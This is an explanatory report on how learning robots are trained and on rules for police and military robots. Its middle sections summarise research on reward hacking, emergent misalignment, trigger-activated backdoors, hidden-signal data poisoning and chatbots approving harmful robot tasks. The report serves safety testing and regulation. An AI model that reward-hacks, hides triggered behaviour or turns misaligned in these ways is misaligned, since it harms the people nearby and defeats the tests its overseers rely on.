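# Rules for training learning robots, and limits on police and military robots

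## How robots learn, and which laws already apply to them

A learning robot is a machine that moves or acts in the physical world and whose behaviour comes at least partly from training, not from hand-written instructions. Warehouse arms, drones and four-legged patrol machines can all be learning robots. The trained program inside, which turns what the robot senses into what it does next, is its policy. (The word comes from engineering and has nothing to do with the written rules of a police force.)

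Older safety rules for robots assumed that somebody had written down what the machine would do and that people would stay out of its way. Vecellio Segate and Daly (2023), in *Encoding the Enforcement of Safety Standards into Smart Robots*, describe how both assumptions are failing. Robots now share rooms with workers, and machine learning lets them take decisions "not directly retrievable from instructions". Anyone writing rules for these robots therefore needs to know how they learned their behaviour, because each stage of training can go wrong in its own way and different people control each one.

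### From general data to a patrol route

In a hypothetical example, a maker wants to sell a four-legged robot to patrol a rail yard at night. Each stage of the robot's development has a counterpart in published work.

The maker starts with a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. Pretraining on general data (pictures, text, recordings of many robots) gives the network rough associations between words, things and motions. Even before it is trained for patrols, it responds to "check the north gate" with movements related to a gate.

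Robots can also learn from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person doing the task. Staff steer the robot round the yard by remote control, and training adjusts the policy until its output resembles theirs. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) describes three less direct kinds of imitation in earlier work on four-legged robots. Some researchers derive a score from raw video and use it to train the policy in simulation, some train the policy on old recordings with no practice on the robot, and some make the policy match reference motions, including those of animals. A rule that regulates the demonstrator's conduct might therefore sometimes have no person to apply to.

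The robot then practises. Engineers write a reward, which is a score the robot is trained to increase. It might gain points for holding the commanded speed and lose points for falling. After the robot tries something, an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored better. Early attempts would wreck a real machine, so this mostly happens in simulation. *Simulation Distillation* (2026) used 4,096 parallel simulated environments for 5,000 rounds of 24 steps, about 490 million steps in all. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reports running the same number of environments on one gaming graphics card. A robot buyer with some skill could therefore retrain its walking policy, and a rule that applied only to makers would not cover this.

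Policies that do well in simulation often do poorly on real robots, a problem engineers call the sim-to-real gap. The usual remedy is to vary the simulation. The torque-driven project changed foot friction, mass, and starting positions and speeds by 5 to 20 per cent, so that the real robot would look like one more variation. This can work well. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) moved a policy from simulation to a real Unitree Go1, a small commercial four-legged robot, with no further training. The policy held a commanded speed about as well as the manufacturer's own controller and recovered better from large disturbances. This is good evidence about balance, but it doesn't show what the robot would do if a child grabbed its leg.

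Not all makers use every stage or follow this order. They often train walking policies only in simulation, and have so far mostly used the large pretrained models to control arms that handle objects. A patrol robot may well use both, with a large pretrained model choosing where to go and a small walking policy moving the legs.

### Frozen policies and in-service learning

Once a robot is at work, its policy may stay fixed until people install a new version. This is called a frozen policy, and it appeals to regulators because the policy that passed the test is the one the robot uses on the job.

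For makers, the appeal of letting robots learn during deployment is more modest. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) finds that a language model coordinating a control policy that is no longer being trained can work around the policy's failures but cannot fix them. When the researchers let the system retrain the policy on its own successful runs, the success rate in held-out trials of three real tasks rose from 38.3 to 50.0 per cent.

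Gains like that explain the interest in in-service learning, in which a robot's policy keeps changing while the robot is in use. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) starts with a pretrained model, adds data that people collected, and then deploys a fleet of robots whose experience keeps improving a shared policy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the idea to 96 robots. In one set of its experiments, operators only labelled outcomes and reset the scene, and the rest of the training data came from the robots' own actions. Robots could run different versions of the policy at the same time, so an inspector who tests one robot tests only the version it is running at that time.

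The line between the two arrangements is blurred, because a robot's behaviour can change even when engineers call its model frozen. In *VLRLA* (2026), the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, but the robot gets better at its tasks as the system feeds the network a running record of past attempts and rewards. *Dejavu* (2025) pairs a frozen model with a growing bank of experience. The system looks up a relevant past moment and uses it to correct the action that the model proposes.

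Both would qualify as "frozen" under a rule that defined the term by the parameters alone. It seems sounder to count the memory as part of the policy, so that a robot is learning in service if Tuesday's experience changes what it does in the same situation on Wednesday. The test needs a minimum threshold, since a robot that only updates its map of the yard would also meet it.

### Why a list of permitted movements stops working

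A traditional factory robot's program specifies its movements: go to point A, close the gripper, go to point B. Barring a fault, the robot does nothing else, so a rule can list the permitted movements and an inspector can check the program against the list.

A trained walking policy has no such entries. *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a network with layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, which is tiny by current standards. The connections between those layers alone amount to about 164,000 numbers, and none of them stands for "step over a rail" or "push". In the torque-driven project, the policy repeatedly takes in the robot's sensed state, its own previous output and the user's command, and returns torques for the motors. A movement results from many such rounds, together with the effects of the ground and anyone in the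 way. An inspector therefore has no way to compare the list with the numbers in the network.

Lists of permitted actions still have some use outside the neural network. In *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, software limits every torque command to what the motors can take before it reaches the robot. A maker can cap speed or patrol area in the same way, whatever the policy outputs. Where a coordinator calls named skills, the maker can restrict which ones it may call. But a robot can cause harm using only permitted actions. For example, a heavy robot that leans on a fallen person may stay within every motor limit. To cover such harms, a rule has to address the outcomes the robot must not cause, the tests that measure how often it causes them anyway, and the training that produced its behavior.

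### Bad teaching, harmful purposes and later changes

Suppose the patrol robot knocks down a track worker. Perhaps no demonstration included a person kneeling beside a rail, or the reward favoured finishing the round quickly. Either way, the robot was trained badly and nobody wanted the result. Rules about training data, rewards and testing before sale suit this kind of accident, and the maker and the regulator mostly want the same thing.

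Now suppose the owner wanted the robot to force trespassers to the ground, and either trained it on demonstrations of that or ordered it to do so. The law could help by prohibiting certain uses and sales, with consequences for whoever trained, bought or commanded the robot. More testing would not help, because a robot taught or ordered to do harm becomes more dangerous as its test scores improve.

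A robot may also be fine on the day of approval but behave differently after an update or two months of in-service learning. This calls for rules about versions, records and repeat tests. Makers already do some of this. The system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* adopts a new policy only after the policy improves the skills it was trained for. That is sensible engineering, but an approval body would also want to know whether anything else got worse.

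One incident can involve more than one of these problems, as when an owner retrains an approved robot to hit people. The problems still need separate rules, because a regulator who checks only whether the system performs accurately addresses only bad teaching.

### Autonomy is a separate matter

Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that EU machinery law uses separate terms for autonomy and self-learning, though it often applies them together. Four cases show how much autonomy and self-learning can differ.

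An officer steers every motion of a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, watching through a camera. The robot has almost no autonomy and has learned nothing. If the officer uses it to carry an explosive to a suspect, it becomes a weaponised robot, and the officer's decision is what should be judged.

Some autonomous weapons do not rely on AI, as the Turkish outlet Anews notes in its coverage of the November 2026 weapons talks in Geneva. A mine, for example, explodes without anyone's approval, but nothing in it was trained, so a rule about training data would not apply to it.

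An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Consider a drone whose target recogniser was trained on images before takeoff and does not change in flight. The drone is not an autonomous weapon if an operator must approve each strike, but removing that step makes it one, even though the trained policy is the same. A rule on autonomous weapons would therefore apply only without the approval step, while a rule on robot learning would cover the training images in either case.

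The last case is a robot that keeps learning while in use, such as a robotic arm without weapons in a fleet, with an operator standing by to reset the scene. It may have only modest autonomy, but because it is still learning, no file describes how it will behave next month.

### Three bodies of law

Which law governs the patrol robot depends on who buys it and for what.

Product safety law governs what makers may sell. The EU's main product safety law for robots is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027. It excludes weapons and machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". It therefore covers the rail company's patrol robot but not a model designed and built for the police. It presumably also covers an ordinary commercial robot that a police force buys, since it was not designed specially for them.

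Laws on police use of force govern the officer, whatever tool the officer uses. Details differ between countries, but human rights law broadly allows force only where it is necessary and proportionate to the threat, and allows lethal force only to protect life. Lawmakers had in mind an officer who is present and may be in danger, but a robot's operator is usually at a safe distance.

Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Governments have failed to agree on additional binding rules specific to these weapons, Anews reports.

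### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 applies across sectors, but Article 2(3), which Verfassungsblog quotes, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. *Recital 24* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies this exclusion on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that public international law is the better framework for lethal force.

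The European Commission's public summary describes the systems as "exclusively designed" for these purposes, which is a little misleading, because the article's wording concerns how they are sold and used. According to the recital, if an army lends its robot to the police, even temporarily, the Act applies and the police must make sure that the robot complies. The recital also places robots on sale for both military and police work under the Act from the start, and exempts an army's use of a civilian robot. A police force cannot easily avoid the Act by relabelling its patrols as national security, since the EU's Court of Justice interprets security exceptions strictly, as Verfassungsblog notes.

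Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, that the Act's check on military systems entering civilian use comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data or trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that procurement and certification standards already bind defence systems in practice. Ajanovic has the stronger point for learning robots, because their behaviour comes from demonstrations and rewards, and the Act does not require an army to keep records of these for a later civilian user.

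The Act's heaviest duties apply to the "high-risk" systems within its scope, and the dates when those duties start have changed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start to the readiness of technical standards. Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026.

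| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the Act's outright prohibitions |
| 2 December 2027 (before the change: 2 August 2026) | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, among them remote biometric identification and police profiling |
| 2 August 2028 (before the change: 2 August 2027) | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products; for machinery, through requirements that the Commission must write into the Machinery Regulation |
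| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were on the market or in use before the rules began |

Late standards were a main reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

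The high-risk rules don't apply to systems already on the market before these dates unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities face a 2030 deadline regardless. It is unclear how this applies to a robot that updates its policy every week.

Purpose-built police robots are the least regulated. They fall outside the Machinery Regulation and so, it seems, outside the machinery route to high-risk status. That leaves mainly the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. Its policing entries cover judgements about people, such as identifying or profiling them, but not how much physical force a robot may use.

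## Identifying what a robot could learn wrongly

A hazard analysis for an ordinary machine lists its parts, the ways each part could fail and the test that would reveal each failure. For a learning robot, the analysis must also cover the training. Bad behaviour can come from four sources: a reward that leaves something out, bad or biased demonstrations and data, deliberately poisoned data, and surroundings that differ from those in training. Each source needs its own test, and a robot that does well on one may do badly on another.

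### A reward that leaves something out

Suppose the rail company also wants its patrol robot to flag suspected cable thieves to a guard. Engineers give the robot 1 point for each correct flag and deduct c points for each wrong one. If a person is a thief with probability p, flagging that person earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. This is above zero only when p exceeds c/(1 + c), so training pushes the policy towards flagging exactly the people above that threshold.

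With c = 0, the threshold is zero and the robot flags everyone. Say 1,000 people cross the yard in a month and 20 of them are thieves. A robot that flags all 1,000 scores 20 points, the same as a perfect robot that flags only the thieves. With c = 9, the threshold is 90 per cent, and the robot that flags everyone scores minus 8,800.

The new reward also has a gap, because the robot loses no points when it fails to flag a thief. If the engineers also deduct m points for each miss, the threshold becomes c/(1 + c + m), which is 50 per cent for c = 9 and m = 8. These two numbers therefore determine how sure the robot must be before a guard stops somebody. The penalty for a wrong flag is also still the same whether the guard asks to see a badge or wrestles the person to the ground.

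Omissions like these often arise because engineers score what is easy to count. They are hard to spot from inside the project because the robot still gets an excellent score. Engineers call it reward hacking when a policy exploits such an omission. To catch these omissions, testers have to measure what the reward leaves out. For the patrol robot, they could fill a yard with actors whose roles they know, count the wrong flags per hundred people, and record how close and how fast the robot came to each person.

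Published evaluations of robot models have a similar gap, because they usually count a run as a success if the object ends up where it should, whatever happened on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored simulated runs by 24 vision-language-action policies against eight kinds of limit, including contact forces above 200 newtons, pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres, and tilting a carried object more than 15 degrees when the task didn't require it. Fifteen policies completed more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks, yet each broke at least one limit in 18 to 28 per cent of runs. On a set of kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of the successful runs broke at least one limit.

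A salt shaker nudged by 6 millimetres can count as a violation, so these are not rates of dangerous behaviour. Fan and colleagues therefore also grade how bad the worst violation was, which separates a contact of 201 newtons from one of 500. The rankings may matter more to a regulator than the rates. The model GR00T-N1.7 had a success rate 24.8 percentage points above that of the older OpenVLA-7B, but stayed within the limits less often (72.0 against 77.4 per cent of runs). Further training on the benchmark's own safety labels raised another model's share of safe runs from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent on one group of tasks. Part of the gap seems to exist because developers had not trained for safety.

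### Bad or biased demonstrations and data

Setting c well does not help if the robot's estimate of p is wrong. A robot that estimates p at 95 per cent for innocent people of one group will flag them even with c = 9.

Such errors can come from demonstrators. If the staff who steered the robot round the yard tended to follow young men in hoods, a policy that imitates them will probably do the same. Errors can also come from pretraining data that nobody at the rail company has ever looked at. A police robot that learned from arrest records could reproduce officers' choices about where to look. These errors make the robot treat people differently in the same situation, which a single incident rarely reveals. The natural test is to repeat the same scene many times, changing only the person.

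In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Hundt, Agnew and colleagues ran an early test of this kind. They used a published robot-arm control method that relied on CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on internet data to match images to captions. In simulation, they gave the arm two blocks, each bearing a passport-style photograph of a different person, and a command such as "pack the criminal block in the brown box". The photographs could not show who was a criminal, so the right response was to do nothing.

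Over 62 commands and 1.3 million trials, the arm did nothing in only 33 per cent of trials. When the command said "criminal" instead of "person", it chose the block with a Black man's face about 10 per cent more often. Across all commands, packing rates differed significantly for 27 of the 28 pairs of race and gender groups. With so many trials, even tiny gaps are statistically significant, but the largest was nearly 12 percentage points.

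The study tested a model that is now out of date, and it covered one method, in simulation, with American racial categories. But it showed that a bias in an image model can affect what a robot picks up, even when nobody who built the robot put the bias there.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues turned to language models as robot planners. One prompt, which closely fits the patrol robot, began "I am a security patrol officer" and had the model rate a person's risk as low, medium or high from only a description such as "Iraqi" or "deaf". Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave "high" an average probability of about 0.4. The probability was 0.5 or more for Black, Arab, Romani, Muslim, Jewish and deaf people, among others, and lowest for Japanese, British and European people. GPT-3.5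 gave "high" a probability near zero for almost everyone, but about 0.5 for Iraqis.

A careless maker could use the probability of the word "high" as p, even though it is not the probability that somebody is a thief. With c just below 1, the threshold would be just under 50 per cent, and the Mistral-based robot would flag people for being Black or deaf while letting others through.

The second experiment asked four chatbots available in December 2023 which of 31 harmful tasks were acceptable. HuggingChat (running Llama 2) approved 10, ChatGPT 8, Gemini 3 and Copilot 1. All four approved taking away a disabled person's mobility aid. The answers depended on wording. Every chatbot rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A test that names the crime in the prompt will therefore miss robots that would commit it when the prompt only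 describes the act.

Azeem and colleagues count a model as unsafe if it fails even once. This strict standard makes sense for finding hazards, but it doesn't measure how often they would occur. The researchers ran each prompt once per condition, looked only at text, and did not connect the models to a robot. The models are also three years old, so the counts don't show how current ones would perform. A robot maker could still run the prompts on a new planner in an afternoon as a first check. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the researchers also call for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

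### When a narrow bad lesson spreads

In the stereotype experiments, the harm resembled the training data. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that the effects of bad training can also spread to subjects the data didn't cover.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training set contained a security hole and no comment about it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20 per cent of the time, for instance saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50 per cent. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

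In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a security course. The model apparently learns something about the intent behind the examples as well as their content. If robots learn similarly, which nobody has yet shown, a recording of a person being pinned to the ground might teach a robot different things depending on the instruction that goes with it.

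One proposed explanation is that bad training examples serve as evidence about what kind of author writes them, and that the resulting estimate affects everything else the model writes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers some support. It identified a pattern of internal activity that an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, already had before fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern during fine-tuning cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misbehaviour without any training on bad examples. This result comes from only one model, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested.

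The effect does not depend on code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial data raised the misaligned rate of Llama-3.3-70B, another open model, from 0 to 40.7 per cent. But these percentages depend on the questions asked and how the answers are scored. The 20 per cent for GPT-4o comes from eight selected questions, and the rate was 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 fixed in advance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also describe the misbehaviour as varying from question to question. Rates also shift substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to re-score the same answers, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. A rule that capped the "misalignment rate" would have to specify the questions, the judge and the threshold, or makers could choose the ones that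 suited them.

Of these experiments, the one closest to robotics is in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026). Gulati and Raval used Gemma3-4B, which takes in both pictures and text, as the large pretrained models in robots do. They fine-tuned it on photographs of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers, then asked it about unrelated everyday pictures. Another AI model scored the worst of three answers to each question from 0 (harmless) to 100. Fine-tuning raised the average score from about 1 to 71.

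The same model scored only 41 on questions without pictures. A version with a lighter form of fine-tuning scored about 1 on those questions, close to normal, but 39 on questions with pictures. A maker that tested that version only on text would have found almost nothing wrong.

After any training on a narrow batch of data, testers should also examine behaviour that has no obvious connection to that data, using pictures or real scenes, and compare it with the robot's behaviour before the training. A patrol robot that has just learned to block trespassers needs another test around track workers and children. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds a sensible control, a second copy trained on similar but harmless data. If both copies get worse, the training has probably damaged the model's general ability, and the bad lesson may not be the cause.

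### Data that somebody poisoned

Poisoning is possible wherever outsiders supply training data: contractors who record demonstrations, public collections of robot recordings, or the users of a robot that learns in service. The poisoner may need to supply only a small part of the total. When Gulati and Raval made 10 per cent of the training examples harmful and left the rest benign, the misalignment score still rose to 39. (The paper prints the identical figure, down to the margin of error, for the lightly tuned model, so one of the two may be a slip.)

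Unlike ordinary bad data, poisoned data may have been designed to get past the tests. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when a trigger, such as a specific word, appeared in the user's message. A patrol robot with a hidden trigger could pass every trial unless testers happened on the trigger.

It is better to check the data. If the maker can trace every batch to its source, it can train a second copy without a doubtful batch and compare the two. This is expensive for a large pretrained model but feasible for a small walking policy. The comparison can also miss behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, so a maker with good reason to suspect a batch should drop it whatever the comparison shows.

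Someone who reads all the training examples can still miss what a robot could learn wrongly from them. In one experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a "teacher" model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They deleted sequences containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences, which would have looked harmless to a reader, could still make another model misaligned. The experiment used language models, but robot makers also train on data that other models produce, so they should record which model produced which data.

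When a robot learns in service, members of the public can poison its training. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, and told people that it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. Within a day users had it posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline, as The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) recounts. Some of the posts involved no learning, because users had typed "repeat after me" and Tay had echoed them. Microsoft said it had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked this one.

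The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If a robot's bad behaviour stops when the troublemaker leaves, the maker has to restrict which commands the robot accepts. If it continues with the next person, the robot has learned it, and the maker has to restore an earlier version. To tell the two apart, the maker can save a copy of the robot's learned state in the morning, let hostile testers work on the robot for a day, and then compare how the robot and the saved copy behave with new people.

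Attackers may also try to bypass a finished robot's safeguards without tampering with its training. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, covers benchmarks for this risk.

### Surroundings unlike those of training

A robot can have a sound reward and honest data and still fail in a place that differs from the one where it trained. Suppose every worker in the training yard wore an orange vest and every actor playing a thief did not. The policy may have learned to flag people without orange vests. In training this looks the same as flagging thieves, but in a yard where the vests are yellow the robot flags the whole night shift. Engineers call this goal misgeneralisation: the policy pursues something that scored well in training but was not what people intended. (Target recognisers in weapons can make the same kind of mistake.)

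Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, built 66 simulated tasks with hazards such as hot pans and narrow gaps. To see which changes do the most harm, they separately varied the layout, the wording of the instruction and the camera image on ten of the tasks. Changing the layout reduced safety the most. Rewording an instruction did little harm as long as it stayed clear and benign, but ambiguous or malicious instructions did a lot of harm.

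With poor images, the robots' movements became riskier before their success rate collapsed. A patrol robot in fog might therefore pass people much too closely while still completing its rounds and logging no problems.

Testers who want to catch this should change one thing at a time (the lighting, the position of the gates, the camera angle) and record near misses as well as collisions. One run that Lyu and colleagues examined would have passed a simple pass-or-fail test because the robot lifted the pot, but the robot spent 62 per cent of the time inside a danger zone or its warning margin.

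A robot may also avoid harm only because it can't do the task. To address this, *HazardArena* (2026) pairs scenes that need the same movements but differ in whether the action is safe. For the patrol robot, testers might use a gate that it has to push open, once with nobody behind it and once with a dummy kneeling there. A robot that opens the gate both times has missed the hazard. If it never opens the gate, testers learn nothing about its safety, because it may be unable to open it.

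The evidence is mixed on whether robots that succeed more often are also safer. Among four models that Lyu and colleagues compared in full, the most successful had the smallest share of unsafe successes, 12.5 per cent against 37.5 per cent for the least successful, whose failures were also more dangerous. But even the best of the four completed only 48 per cent of its tasks. Fan and colleagues tested much more successful policies and found that the rankings for success and safety differed. Perhaps basic competence removes clumsy accidents first, and the remaining risk depends on whether developers trained the robot for safety. Either way, a robot with a high success rate still needs a safety test.

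All of these results are limited because laboratories differ from the places where robots will work. The simulated scenes in *SafeVLA-Bench* contain no people. Its limit of 200 newtons comes from a standard for robots that work beside people, but Fan and colleagues use it only as a stand-in and say that their limits are not thresholds for certifying hardware. They also found unsafe successes in a small pilot with a real arm, so the simulator alone does not explain the problem. *ForesightSafety-VLA* covers only simulated tabletop work, and the experiments on narrow bad data tested models that answer questions.

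None of these experiments put a learning robot among members of the public. They are good evidence that each kind of failure can happen and that common tests miss it, but they can't be used to estimate how many people a patrol robot would wrongly flag or knock over in a year. A real robot has speed limits and emergency stops that would prevent some of the harm, while rain, wear on the robot's feet and frightened people would add hazards that no simulator included. Estimating those rates requires supervised trials at the actual site, in which staff log near misses and the robot's running time.

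## Writing rules for training data, teachers and goals

Testing can reveal bad behavior only after a robot has learned it, and may miss behavior that appears only in response to a hidden trigger. Training rules apply earlier, to the recordings and rewards used to train the robot. They have to specify what data a robot may learn from, who may teach it, who may set its rewards, which skills nobody may teach it, and who checks compliance. At present, makers mostly decide these matters themselves.

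### Are robots like children or police dogs?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed that engineers write a program resembling a child's mind and then educate it, instead of trying to write one resembling an adult's. He expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the pupil but still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent, which describes the maker of a patrol robot fairly well.

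The computer scientist De Kai takes the comparison further in *Raising AI* (2025). He argues that AI systems pick up attitudes from people's conduct much as children do from adults, so everyone whose behaviour ends up in the data is partly a parent. A robot likewise learns from what its teachers do, even if they meant to teach something else.

Parenting is a weak basis for rules, though. Parents become less responsible for a child's actions as the child grows up and can answer for them. A robot never can, so letting a maker plead that its robot had grown up would give it an excuse that no other manufacturer has. A regulator would also have nobody to fine if millions of people counted as the robot's parents.

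Police dogs are a closer match because they can hurt people and no court can inspect what they have learned. Police forces commonly certify a dog together with its handler, retest the pair periodically and keep training logs.

The US Supreme Court considered what such records prove in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). A drug-detection dog named Aldo had alerted at the door of Clayton Harris's truck, and the deputy searched the truck and found ingredients for methamphetamine. Aldo had not been trained to detect any of those ingredients. At a later stop Aldo alerted again, and the deputy found nothing of interest. Aldo's certificate had lapsed, and the deputy had kept field records only of alerts that led to arrests.

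Florida's highest court wanted the dog's full field record, including false alerts. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that good results in certification or a recent training programme can be enough, provided the defendant may challenge the quality of the tests. The justices reasoned that field records mislead because a dog that alerts on a car with no drugs in it may be correctly responding to a lingering smell, and when a dog misses drugs, the error isn't recorded because nobody searches the car.

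Only part of this applies to robots. The patrol robot also leaves no record of the thieves it fails to flag, so a trial with actors is the better way to count misses. But the robot can easily log every flag with video, distance and speed, so there is little reason for a rule to excuse anyone from keeping field records.

Neither comparison accounts for copying the same policy to many robots. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 working hours and each robot works 2,000 hours a year. One robot would have the fault about once in five years. A fleet of 5,000 robots running the same policy would have it about 1,000 times a year, perhaps many times on the same night if fog triggers it. A fault rate that is acceptable for one dog may therefore be far too high for a fleet.

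Copying also has advantages. Testers can put a thousand copies of a robot through the same trial, which they can't do with a dog, and a maker can restore an earlier version if new training turns out badly. Restoring works only if the maker kept the old version and can reach every robot, and it doesn't undo injuries the robot has already caused. Because each robot is just one copy, training rules should apply to batches of data and versions of the policy.

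### What data to allow and what to record

The most permissive rule lets makers use any data and sets requirements only for the finished robot. This places little burden on makers, but after an accident investigators have no training data records to trace. The strictest rule allows only data that the maker collected or licensed example by example, which would exclude nearly every large pretrained model.

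A record-keeping rule lies between the two, but it has to work even when suppliers disclose very little. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the public information sheet for a model that plans robots' tasks, describes the training data in one sentence (the data for a general Gemini model, plus further sets on tasks in the physical world) and refers readers to another sheet for details. A robot maker who builds on this model can't document the origin of every example, but can document which version it used and what limits the supplier set. Here, the supplier forbids users to rely on the model for work where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone.

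The data that teach a robot its particular job are often much smaller than its pretraining data. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that engineers can adapt one of Google DeepMind's models to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. An inspector could watch all of them in a day. It therefore makes sense to ask for full records of this last stage and fewer records of pretraining, where inspectors have to rely more on tests for bias. Simulated practice can run to hundreds of millions of steps, so the maker can keep the code and settings instead of the steps themselves.

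A clause along these lines might read:

> For each batch of training data, the maker must record who collected it, when and where; the instruction attached to each demonstration; which examples the maker removed or relabelled; any AI model that produced the data; and every policy version trained on it. If a supplier withholds these facts about a model the maker bought, the maker must record the supplier, the exact version and the supplier's limits on use. Within five working days of a request, the maker must identify every robot running a policy trained on a given batch.

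An auditor can check compliance with the last sentence in a drill, by naming a batch of data and timing the response. The main burden is maintaining discipline in the laboratory, where engineers mix and discard data sets all week.

In the EU, Article 10 of the AI Act sets many of the same requirements for high-risk systems. Makers must document where their data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, and what they assume it measures. They must also look for gaps and for biases that could affect safety or lead to discrimination. The data sets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors, and must reflect the setting where people will use the system. For the rail yard, that would mean recordings made at night and in the rain, with workers in the vests they actually wear. Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative",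 so an inspector needs a clause or a standard that sets one.

Article 10 will not apply directly to most robots, however, because its requirements will reach machinery only through the Machinery Regulation. The French workplace-safety body EUROGIP points out that until the Commission has added them to that regulation, makers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. By October 2026 only a quality-management standard had been published, so this option gave makers little guidance on data.

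The 2026 amendments to the Act remove one obstacle to testing for bias. To find out whether a robot treats ethnic groups differently, its maker needs data about ethnicity, which privacy law protects closely. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that providers of high-risk systems could already process such data to detect bias, and that a new Article 4a extends this permission to users of those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

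China has gone furthest in writing rules specifically for robots. In February 2026 its industry ministry released a system of standards for humanoid robots and "embodied AI". According to *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*, a trade article in Robot Today, one of the system's six pillars covers vision-language-action models and their data, from collection through training to use. More than 120 institutions and companies, including the robot makers Unitree and AgiBot, helped draft the system. Such a system is largely a framework for more detailed standards, so its practical force depends on what those standards require.

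Robot Today notes that ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, does not cover how a robot's AI learns, even after a large expansion in 2025, and neither does the American version. A draft ISO standard for robots that have to balance (ISO 25785-1) focuses on falls. General-purpose standards fill part of the gap. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers the quality of data for machine learning, including labelling, and IEEE 7003 sets out a process for finding and documenting algorithmic bias. Rule-writers can cite both for methods, but neither was written for machines that can physically hurt people.

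### Who may teach

The second decision is who may teach the robot. A maker could accept demonstrations from anybody, which brings in variety cheaply but also lets in pranksters and people who want to poison the data. It could use only its own trained staff, or a regulator could license teachers the way drivers are licensed. Licensing seems excessive for a robot that folds towels, and it would take years to set up. A register of teachers kept by the maker would be quicker and would still let an auditor find out who taught the robot.

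A good rule for teachers covers the people who steer the robot and also those who only label outcomes, because the robot learns the wrong lesson from a wrong label. When the robot imitates old video or the motions of animals, the person who chose the recordings is the closest thing to a teacher, so the rule covers that person too.

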